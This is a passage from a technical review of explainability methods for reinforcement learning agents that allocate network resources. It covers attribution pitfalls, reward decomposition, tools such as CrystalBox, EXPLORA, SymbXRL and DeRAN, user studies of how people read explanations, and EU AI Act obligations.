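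- **Watching nearby enemies.** Enemies seemed more salient when they were close to the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship, and moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect on their saliency.

The Amidar agent did depend on the displayed score, as the high saliency suggested, but inferring from the map how it used the score would have been a mistake. These experiments covered only two games and one type of agent, and the Breakout agent may still aim at tunnels in some parts of the screen. However, later theory supports the general warning. Bilodeau and colleagues' 2022 impossibility theorem shows that complete and linear attribution methods cannot reliably reveal how an output responds to a change in an input.

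Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim so that it predicts some behaviour. For the admission agent, "it is cautious about congestion" could become "it has learned to keep 20 percent of bandwidth free, so it will reject any request that would use this reserve". A simulation could disprove the second claim.

### Changing the state and running the agent again

The most direct way to find a trigger is to change the state and rerun the agent. Starting from a delay of 9 milliseconds, an engineer could try 8, 7 and 6 and find that the action switches from "raise" to "hold" between 7 and 6. This shows the operator whether changing an input would change the action, and it takes only a few runs of the agent.

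The engineer has to decide what else changes along with the delay. Changing only the delay value the agent receives shows how it would respond to a faulty counter. To learn how it would respond to lighter traffic, the engineer should reduce the traffic in a simulator and let queue and delay fall together. Atrey and colleagues did the equivalent when they changed the game instead of individual pixels. They also warn against "fat-hand" interventions, which accidentally change something else that matters. For example, adding users to lengthen a queue would also change the channel conditions if the new users had poor channels.

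A threshold found in this way may apply only near the state the engineer tested. With heavier video demand, the same agent might not raise the allocation until the delay reached 9 milliseconds. Trying ten values of each of 15 inputs in every combination would take 10¹⁵ runs, so someone has to choose which combinations matter. If the agent has a memory, the engineer should also restore it before each run.

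Even a complete list of thresholds would not explain the trade-off. The engineer would know that the agent raises at 7 milliseconds, but not what benefit it predicts from doing so.

### Splitting the predicted return into its parts

Reward decomposition addresses the trade-off. The reward of a network agent is usually a sum of terms, such as one for late packets and one for video quality. Instead of one Q-value per action, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each term, and chooses the action with the highest total. In the running example, the earlier totals of −4 and −6 might divide like this:

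| Action | Late packets | Video shortfall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Hold | −5 | −1 | −6 |

Raising saves 4 points on late packets and loses 2 points on video. The operator can also see that "hold" would have the higher total if video counted more than twice as much as it does now, provided the agent's later decisions stayed the same.

These parts belong to the calculation that selects the action, so they come closer to the agent's own reason than a separate model would. But *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2023) notes that the method requires changing how the agent is trained, and that it was designed for agents that learn Q-values and tested on simple grid games.

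CrystalBox produces a similar breakdown for an agent that has already been trained. Patel and colleagues developed it for controllers such as those that choose the quality of each few-second piece of a streamed video. In their example, a controller chose medium quality in one state and high quality in another, although the states' recent histories looked similar. LIME listed the same top features for both actions in both states: recent download times, the sizes of recent pieces and the amount of video in the buffer. An operator could not learn from this list why the choices differed.

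CrystalBox instead forecasts the return from each action, divided into picture quality, changes in quality and stalling. High quality would probably have made the video stall in the first state, but it would not have done so in the second.

To train the forecaster, Patel and colleagues replay recorded network conditions in a simulator while the controller makes the decisions. They add up each part of the reward that follows and train a separate neural network to predict these sums from the state and the action. Some runs begin with an action the controller would not have chosen, so the forecaster also learns about alternatives. Its forecasts were more accurate than those from two methods that sampled recorded conditions, for video and for an agent that controls how fast a sender transmits data. Each forecast took less than 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 milliseconds for sampling.

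The forecasts can also expose a badly chosen reward. Patel and colleagues studied cases in which a video controller lowered the quality although conditions seemed good. In each case, they compared the forecasts for lowering and keeping the quality, and identified the part of the reward that differed most. When stalling had a weight of 100, it was usually that part. With weights of 25 and 10, the controller lowered quality in such states less often, and stalling was less often the part that differed most. A designer who knew only that buffer size was influential would not have known which weight to change.

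However, the forecaster learns what tends to follow an action, not how the controller chose it. A controller that picked medium quality because of an irrelevant habit would get the same favourable forecast as one that had learned to avoid stalling. CrystalBox is therefore more useful for judging whether an action was good than for explaining why the agent took it. If the forecast for the chosen action is clearly worse than the forecast for another, the operator has found a possible mistake.

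The forecasts also depend on the recordings. The video recordings came from the logs of a public live-streaming platform, and most of the connections were much faster than the highest quality required. The forecaster therefore had few examples of the poor conditions that operators most need to understand. Replaying recordings assumes that outside conditions do not react to the agent. This assumption is reasonable for one viewer's internet connection, but less so for a radio cell whose transmissions affect its neighbours.

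### Turning the policy into a decision tree

A single decision tree could give the triggers for all of an agent's actions, with branches such as "if the delay is above 7 milliseconds and video demand is below 30 blocks, raise". Fiandrino and colleagues describe two systems that build such trees for network software. Metis converts a trained neural network into a tree or a hypergraph (a graph in which one link can join several items). Trustee builds a tree from the model and its training data.

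Trees vary widely in how well they match an agent. Asdikian and colleagues cite a tree that reproduced 94 percent of one network-management agent's decisions, while the trees that Fiandrino and colleagues trained on their slicing agents reached at most 59 percent.

A simplified model can match an agent's recorded decisions perfectly and still misidentify what triggered those decisions. If queue and delay always rise together, a tree that tests only the delay will reproduce every recorded decision of an agent that reads only the queue, but it will wrongly predict that a faulty delay counter can change the agent's decisions. Any simplified model that learns from recorded decisions has this weakness, so its accuracy should also be checked on states where the usual correlations fail.

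### Recording what follows each action

EXPLORA, the method that Fiandrino and colleagues developed after finding SHAP unsuitable for their agents, records the consequences of actions instead of the inputs that led to them. It builds a graph as the agent runs:

1. Each distinct action, meaning a complete choice of blocks and schedulers for the three slices, becomes a node.
2. Each node stores the bitrates, packet counts and buffer sizes that followed the action.
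3. A link joins each action to the one the agent took next.

EXPLORA then sorts the links by what changed (the blocks, the schedulers, both or neither) and trains a small decision tree to associate each type of change with changes in the KPIs. When the agent that favours throughput changed both, buffer size usually changed a lot. When it kept the same blocks and changed only the schedulers, throughput stayed steady. The whole analysis took 2.3 seconds on average, compared with 26 hours for SHAP.

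The graph shows operators what usually happens after an action, but it does not isolate the action's effect. Suppose an agent raises the low-latency share only when a burst of traffic arrives. The queue may be longer after "raise" than after "hold", even though it would have been longer still without the extra blocks. An operator who compared the two nodes might wrongly conclude that raising the share makes queues worse.

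One of EXPLORA's results may have a similar explanation. Fiandrino and colleagues report, to their surprise, that the throughput agent keeps its schedulers and changes the blocks in order to reduce throughput. But this agent earns most of its reward from throughput, so it has little reason to reduce throughput on purpose. The drop could be a side effect of giving blocks to another slice or the result of a worse channel. Repeating the same traffic and channel conditions in a simulator with a different action would distinguish between these explanations.

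EXPLORA can also use the graph to override the agent. If an action's record suggests a lower reward than the recent average, EXPLORA can replace that action with a neighbouring one that has a better record. These replacements improved the median bitrate by 4 percent.

### Describing behaviour with logical rules

EXPLORA's graph can have a node for every possible allocation, which for these slicing agents means up to 31,752 nodes, far too many to read. *SymbXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 180 by replacing numbers with logical terms. A KPI becomes a direction and a quartile, so "inc(bitrate, Q4)" means the bitrate has risen into the top quarter of the values observed so far. Block counts become ranges. Part of the reduction comes from describing each slice separately, whereas each node in EXPLORA covers all three slices.

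SymbXRL counts how often these terms occur and which ones occur together. The throughput agent kept the video slice's blocks within one range 93 percent of the time and adapted to traffic mainly by changing the scheduler. The agent meant to favour low latency did only slightly better for the low-latency slice than the throughput agent did. Duttagupta and colleagues conclude that changing the reward weights was not enough to produce the desired behaviour. This conclusion is useful to whoever sets the trade-off, and they could not have got it from a ranking of state features.

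Duttagupta and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are easier to read because they leave out detail. If buffers above 60 packets fall in the top quarter, buffers of 61 and 200 packets look the same in the rules, even if the agent treats them very differently. The boundaries also move as new data arrive, so the same term can refer to different buffer sizes on a quiet morning and after a busy evening. And even if the agent often chooses a certain range of blocks when throughput is high, the high throughput may not be the cause.

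SymbXRL can also steer an agent by looking up similar past states and choosing the action that brought the highest reward. Duttagupta and colleagues tested this on an agent that decides which of seven users an antenna array should serve at once. Steering raised the median total reward by 11.76 percent, compared with 0.07 percent when they used Metis to improve the agent. They also used steering to exclude one user for about 500 steps. The steered agent still received more reward than the original, while simply deleting that user from each decision lowered the reward.

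These gains come from looking up similar situations in a record of states, actions and rewards. They show that the agent had sometimes done better in such situations, but the lookup would work even if the logical terms did not capture why the agent acted.

### Replacing the agent with a readable policy

The gap between an explanation and the agent disappears if the explanation makes the decisions. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take this approach with DeRAN, an Open RAN controller that they presented in May. They first train an ordinary deep reinforcement learning agent, then turn it into a policy that an operator can read:

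1. **Name the concepts.** Experts define a few quantities, such as "low-latency stress", and list the measurements that each may use. Small neural networks learn to compute them as values between 0 and 1.
2. **Fit a formula or rules.** For continuous actions, a search program looks for a short formula that reproduces the agent's output. For choices between separate actions, it learns if-then rules.
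3. **Check the action.** A safety stage corrects actions that break fixed limits. If it predicts poor service, it substitutes an earlier decision that worked in a similar situation.

In one run, the formula for the low-latency slice was

output = 1.74s + 1.26s² + 0.62sl − 0.74q

where s is the stress on the slice, l is the load and q is the channel quality. DeRAN computes an output like this for each slice and derives the shares of blocks from them. With load and quality both at 0.5, raising the stress from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the output by 1.12, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 increases it by 1.53. An engineer can therefore see that the response becomes steeper as stress grows, which no single attribution score would reveal.

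The rules for moving a phone to another cell are even easier to check. The first rule switches the phone if the new cell's signal is better by more than 0.12 and its load is below 0.47. If the new cell's signal is 0.65, the current cell's is 0.50, and the new cell's load is 0.50, the load is too high for this rule. The other two rules don't apply either, so the phone stays. If the load fell to 0.45, the phone would switch. The rules therefore show both what triggers a switch and how the decision would change under different conditions.

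Lu and colleagues tested DeRAN on a working 5G network with 14 smartphones. It earned 78 percent of the original agent's total reward for slicing and 87 percent for moving phones between cells. They also trained versions of Metis and SymbXRL on the same decisions and let them control the network:

| | Original agent | DeRAN | SymbXRL | Metis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slicing: median reward | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
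| Slicing: size of the policy, in symbols or nodes | – | 56 | 206 | 532 |
| Moving phones: median reward | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Moving phones: size of the policy | – | 26 | 152 | 103 |

With its safety stage, DeRAN missed slicing throughput targets in 3.6 percent of cases, compared with 7.4 percent for the original agent. Without that stage, DeRAN's formulas missed the targets in 17.6 percent of cases, more than twice as often as the agent they replaced, and the reward fell from 78 to 62 percent of the original agent's.

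The safety stage is also harder to read than the formulas. A small neural network predicts the risk, and when the predicted risk is too high, a stored decision replaces the formula's action. An operator investigating such an action needs to know that the replacement happened and which past situation the stored decision came from.

The concepts could also mislead. Experts named them, but training selects values that help reproduce the original agent's output, so "low-latency stress" might not measure what an engineer would call stress. Lu and colleagues used integrated gradients to check that each concept depended on the right measurements. The design already prevents a concept from using any others, so that part of the check could hardly fail. The direction of each effect is more informative. They report that a higher error rate raises the stress value, although their list of inputs describes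 that measurement as a delay.

DeRAN's formulas describe how the policy responds to the network, but the numbers in them come from imitating the original agent. To learn why low-latency stress has a coefficient of 1.74, an operator would still have to examine that agent's reward.

In *inRAN*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the trade-off explicit instead. Their slicing controller uses readable formulas to predict service quality, and a solver then looks for the smallest allocation that meets a stated limit, such as a delay below 100 milliseconds at least 90 percent of the time. The controller trains several versions of the formulas on different samples of data and adds a larger safety margin when their predictions disagree. In tests on a radio testbed, it met its requirement with an assurance ratio of 92.67 percent. An operator can read the objective and the limit, and can change the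 limit without working out new reward weights. The formulas change as the controller learns, though, so anyone investigating a past decision needs the version used at the time.

### Explanations inside the policy network

A self-explaining network, such as the agent that Nowosadko and colleagues built to connect phones to base stations, produces its output by adding up weighted inputs. Their agent performed almost as well as an ordinary network, with an average return of 1.78 compared with 1.80, while the best conventional rule averaged 1.43. The difference between the two networks is much smaller than the variation between test episodes, which was about 0.25.

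Nowosadko and colleagues also compare the chosen action with the alternatives. For each input, they take its contribution to the chosen action and subtract its largest contribution to any other action. They call the result a sway score. This comes closer to explaining why the agent preferred one action, but the competing action can be different for each input. Suppose two inputs contribute as follows:

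| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Action B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Action C | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The sway scores are 3 − 4 = −1 and 2 − 3 = −1, so both inputs appear to count against the action that won. Comparing the chosen action with B alone gives −1 and +2, which add up to its actual lead of 1. An operator who wants to know why the phone joined one station rather than another should compare those two actions directly.

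The contributions show which inputs drove an action more exactly than SHAP does, because the network actually adds them up. But a second neural network inside the agent computes the weights, and why it produces those weights remains hidden. Nowosadko and colleagues also note that the explanations cover one moment at a time and may miss a longer strategy, such as staying with a weak station to avoid switching twice.

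### Why two methods that agree can both mislead

To validate their global explanations, Nowosadko and colleagues compared them with three established attribution methods. The explanations correlated strongly with DeepLIFT and with a method that multiplies each input by its gradient, but only weakly with a gradient-based version of SHAP. They treat the strong correlations as support for their approach.

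Some of this agreement follows from the design. Training encourages the agent's weights to change little between similar states. If they stay nearly constant around a state, each weight almost equals the gradient for its input, so multiplying the input by either one gives nearly the same number. DeepLIFT works in a similar way when its reference is zero. The three methods can therefore agree because they do almost the same calculation, however an engineer interprets the result.

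Two methods can also agree with each other and both miss what determined the action. For the agent that raises the low-latency share when either the queue is long or the delay is high, plain gradients and one-at-a-time changes both score the two inputs at zero whenever both conditions hold.

Disagreement between explanations is just as hard to interpret. The weak correlation with the SHAP method could mean that one of the explanations is inaccurate, or that the two compare the decision with different reference states.

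Changing an input is a better test because it compares an explanation with the agent instead of with another explanation. If the self-explaining agent gives signal strength a weight of 2 for an action, raising the signal-strength reading by 0.1 should raise that action's output by about 0.2. If the output rises by much more or less, the weights have shifted, and the contributions describe only the original state.

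## Do attributions help the people who run networks?

An xApp can act up to 100 times a second, so nobody can review its decisions one by one. People step in before deployment, after a fault, or when they want the agent to behave differently. Whether an attribution helps them depends on what they have to decide and how much time they have.

### Who needs an explanation, and when?

| User | Decision | Time available | What would help |
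|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer approving an agent | Whether to deploy it | Days or weeks | Whether the agent depends on inputs it should ignore, and how it acts in rare conditions |
| Operations team tracing a fault | Whether to override the agent or switch it off | Minutes | What happened in this cell, and which setting to change |
| Designer of the reward | Whether to change its weights | Days | What the agent expects to gain and lose under each term |
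| Auditor | Whether the operator met its obligations | Weeks or months | Which command the network carried out, and which version of the agent produced it |

State-feature scores are best suited to an engineer who has to approve an agent's decisions, because they can reveal a suspicious input. *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks* (Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that reroutes traffic through a path that looks congested, so an engineer has to decide whether to trust the system or override it. The scores are less suited to tracing a fault.

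*AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that global rankings of inputs often fail to explain why one cell or one period performed badly. It adds that operators need to know which setting to adjust, such as transmit power, scheduling weights or a slice's resources. Most state features are measurements that nobody can set directly, so the operations team cannot tell from a high score for queue length what to do. The survey recommends what-if analyses instead, but Saulières notes that such methods are under-represented in reinforcement learning research.

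Fiandrino and colleagues want operators to be able to override or inhibit an agent according to goals they have set in advance. This suits the speed of an xApp because a rule, unlike a person, can act within milliseconds.

### Do practitioners read SHAP plots correctly?

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested 119 people who work with machine learning. They studied a model that predicts whether a person has a high income, then answered five multiple-choice questions, including which feature they would remove from the model and which change to a person's data would reverse the prediction. A control group had only the usual code and data, and four other groups each also had an explanation tool.

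| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 59.2% | 19.7 minutes |
| SHAP plots | 42.4% | 4.6 minutes |
| Interactive tool that includes SHAP | 41.7% | 4.6 minutes |

The other two tools produced similar results. Kaur and colleagues conclude that people with explanations settled for the first plausible answer, often the most obvious reading of a plot. People in the control group read the documentation and wrote their own code far more often.

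The size of the gap depends partly on the test. The researchers deliberately included wrong answers that looked right on the plots, and the control group used about twice as many hints as the SHAP group. But earlier studies that Kaur and colleagues cite also found that people over-trusted models, treating the existence of an explanation as a sign that the model was accurate.

An engineer could make the same mistake with an allocation agent. If an attribution plot ranks queue length first, the ranking looks sensible, and the engineer might approve the agent without checking how it responds to a faulty queue reading. Requiring an attribution for every agent could therefore make approval less careful.

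### What do people learn about an agent?

Attributions can help people notice that an agent is using an input it shouldn't. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), participants watched two agents play Breakout. One of them relied on "hint pixels", dots that the researchers had added to the screen. From the videos alone, 67.7 percent of participants thought this agent mainly used the ball. After they watched the same videos with saliency maps, the same percentage correctly named the hint pixels. The percentages are consistent with only 31 participants, and everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may also have helped. Still, the participants' task was close to that of an engineer deciding whether to approve an agent.

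Inferring an agent's goal is harder. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pacman agents with four rewards, including one for losing a life as fast as possible. They asked 100 online participants to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of one decision. Guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time.

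| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map (feature attribution) | 22.5% |

When participants saw saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Participants were often overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. An operator who asks staff whether they find an attribution helpful may therefore learn little about whether it works. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead recommends testing whether people can predict an agent's actions or goal.

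The goal test is hard to pass for a method that explains only the next action. But people do draw conclusions about an agent's goals from attributions, as Mehyeddine and colleagues did when they described an optical agent's rejections as strategic reservation.

Showing the parts of the predicted return works better for questions about goals. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues had 124 people without AI training watch an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. One group saw only the game. The others also saw saliency maps, bars showing the predicted reward of each type, or both. Afterwards, everyone described how the agent made decisions.

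Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, the bars had a clear effect (p = 0.012), while the maps had a weaker effect that could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.086). The agent also had a flaw that a reward designer would want to find. It expected penalties for harming allies even when it was attacking enemies. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars.

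More information also had drawbacks. At three of the 14 decisions, people who saw both explanations were the worst at predicting the agent's choice, and those who saw neither were the best. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) also found that reward bars helped people judge agents' preferences, in a driving simulation with 127 participants and in Pacman with 159. This test favoured the bars because they display almost exactly what participants were asked about.

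### Which decisions should people see?

An engineer has time to examine only a few of an agent's decisions, so the choice of examples matters. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2020), Huber, Weitz and colleagues showed 134 online participants five short clips of each of three Pacman agents. Some participants saw random clips, while others saw a varied set of moments when the agent's choice mattered most, as measured by how much its Q-values differed between actions. Half of each group also saw saliency maps.

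Among people who saw no saliency maps, those shown the selected moments identified the better agent in 2.1 of three comparisons on average, compared with 1.63 for those shown random clips. The first group was also better at naming the objects that mattered to each agent's strategy. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference to either task, although written descriptions of the agents improved slightly. In pilot tests, an agent that had not yet learned which information was important had widely scattered highlights, which some people took as a sign that it was thorough.

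For a network agent, this suggests showing an engineer the moments when a wrong allocation would do the most harm, instead of a ranking averaged over 1,000 ordinary states. The approach is easy to apply to a DQN.

These experiments used games, and most participants were not experts. A network engineer may find a score labelled "packet delay" easier to interpret than a highlighted patch of screen, though the practitioners in Kaur and colleagues' experiment misread plots whose features were clearly labelled.

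Explanations are harder to use during live operation because people have to read or listen to them while doing something else. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026), 38 people played a cooking game with an agent. Some received text or spoken messages that accurately reported the task the agent had selected, such as fetching an onion. The messages did not significantly improve performance, and the spoken ones weakened participants' sense of a bond with the agent. With so few people in three groups, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

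Fernandes and Sardinha also describe an earlier Minecraft experiment in which simple status messages helped novices, while experts performed worse with explanations. If network staff respond the same way, an operations team might do better requesting explanations than receiving them constantly during a fault.

### Evidence from network engineers

No published trial appears to have had network engineers use attributions to approve or troubleshoot an allocation agent. The closest work is by Rezaei and colleagues, who used a language model to turn SHAP values into written explanations. The SHAP values were for a model that predicts the error rate of a proposed connection in an optical network and does not allocate resources.

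Two senior researchers rated 40 explanations from the new method and 40 from a simpler one. The new method averaged 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.77 for the simpler one. Its explanations were rated correct 97.5 percent of the time, compared with 96.3 percent, a difference of one rating in 80. "Correct" meant that the text matched the SHAP values. If those values misrepresented the model, clear writing would make the error more convincing. The raters did not have to make any decisions about a network.

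There is also little evidence from working networks. *From Data to Deployment* (2026), a review of AI tools for 5G and 6G, describes a method that reached its target for confidence in attributions with 16.67 percent less computing time than a competing method. But the test used artificial traffic and a single measure of confidence. The review concludes that such results do not show that a method is trustworthy in the real world.

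### What do standards and law require?

Lu and colleagues list explainability among the strict requirements of production networks, along with low latency, safety and fairness. They relate it to specifications from the O-RAN Alliance, which defines Open RAN's interfaces, and to 3GPP's mobile standards and ETSI's European telecoms standards. They also describe a route to certification through Open Testing and Integration Centres.

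A laboratory can certify an agent only against a criterion that the agent can fail. For example, a test can disprove the claim "The agent still raises the low-latency share when one counter fails." That makes it a better criterion than "The supplier provides SHAP values," which would be easy to check but would teach the laboratory little about how the agent behaves.

The European Union's AI Act may also impose duties. The 2024 text classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes public communications networks. The duties for these systems are now due to apply from December 2027.

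Whether they cover an allocation agent depends on the meaning of "safety component". The Act's definition includes a component whose failure endangers people or property. For critical infrastructure, the preamble gives a narrower description, of systems that protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. An agent that divides spectrum between video and ordinary data would probably fall outside both descriptions. An agent that allocates blocks for emergency calls or remote-controlled machinery is a harder case, because its failure could endanger people but the network cannot run without something that allocates blocks.

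If the duties apply, the system must keep logs and come with enough information for its users to interpret its output. People must be able to override it, and the Act mentions their tendency to rely too much on automated output. These duties don't require Shapley values. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, but that right doesn't cover critical-infrastructure systems.

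### How to report an attribution

Since people tend to take a plot at face value, a report should include the information and tests that could prove the obvious reading wrong:

1. **Define the score.** Name the output and its unit, the background data and the rule for filling in unknown features.
2. **Repeat the calculation.** Use new samples of background data to see which differences are larger than chance. Retrain the agent with other random seeds to see whether the ranking is typical of the design or specific to this agent.
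3. **Randomise the weights.** Compare the scores with those of many untrained networks.
4. **Predict and test.** As Atrey and colleagues did for game-playing agents, write down what should happen if the top feature changes, then change it in a simulator.

Retraining may take days, so it is best done at the approval stage. During a fault, an operations team can reuse the retraining results and run only quick tests, such as changing one input and rerunning the agent.

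For the decision to raise the low-latency share in the running example, a report might look like this, with invented results:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Output | Q-value of "raise" minus Q-value of "hold": 2 in this state, 0.5 on average in the background |
| Background and filling-in | 1,000 states from normal evenings; marginal |
| Scores | Queue +0.9, delay +0.4, channel +0.4, demand −0.2 |
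| New background samples | Queue always first; delay and channel change places, so they are tied |
| Ten retrained agents | Queue first in six, delay first in four |
| 100 networks with random weights | Queue has 15 to 35 percent of the total absolute score, compared with 47 percent in the trained agent |
| Prediction | With a short queue reading, the agent would hold |
| Test | The output falls from 2 to 0.6, so the agent still raises |

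The scores add up to 1.5, as they should, and the queue's lead holds up under both new background data and the comparison with random weights. But the prediction is still wrong. A faulty queue reading would not have changed this decision, because the high delay and the poor channel are enough to make the agent raise.

The engineer then reduces the low-latency traffic in the simulator, which lowers both the queue and the delay, and this time the agent chooses "hold". The engineer can now report that lighter traffic would have changed the action, but a wrong queue reading alone would not. To find out whether raising the share helped users, the engineer would replay the original traffic with "hold" instead and count the late packets.
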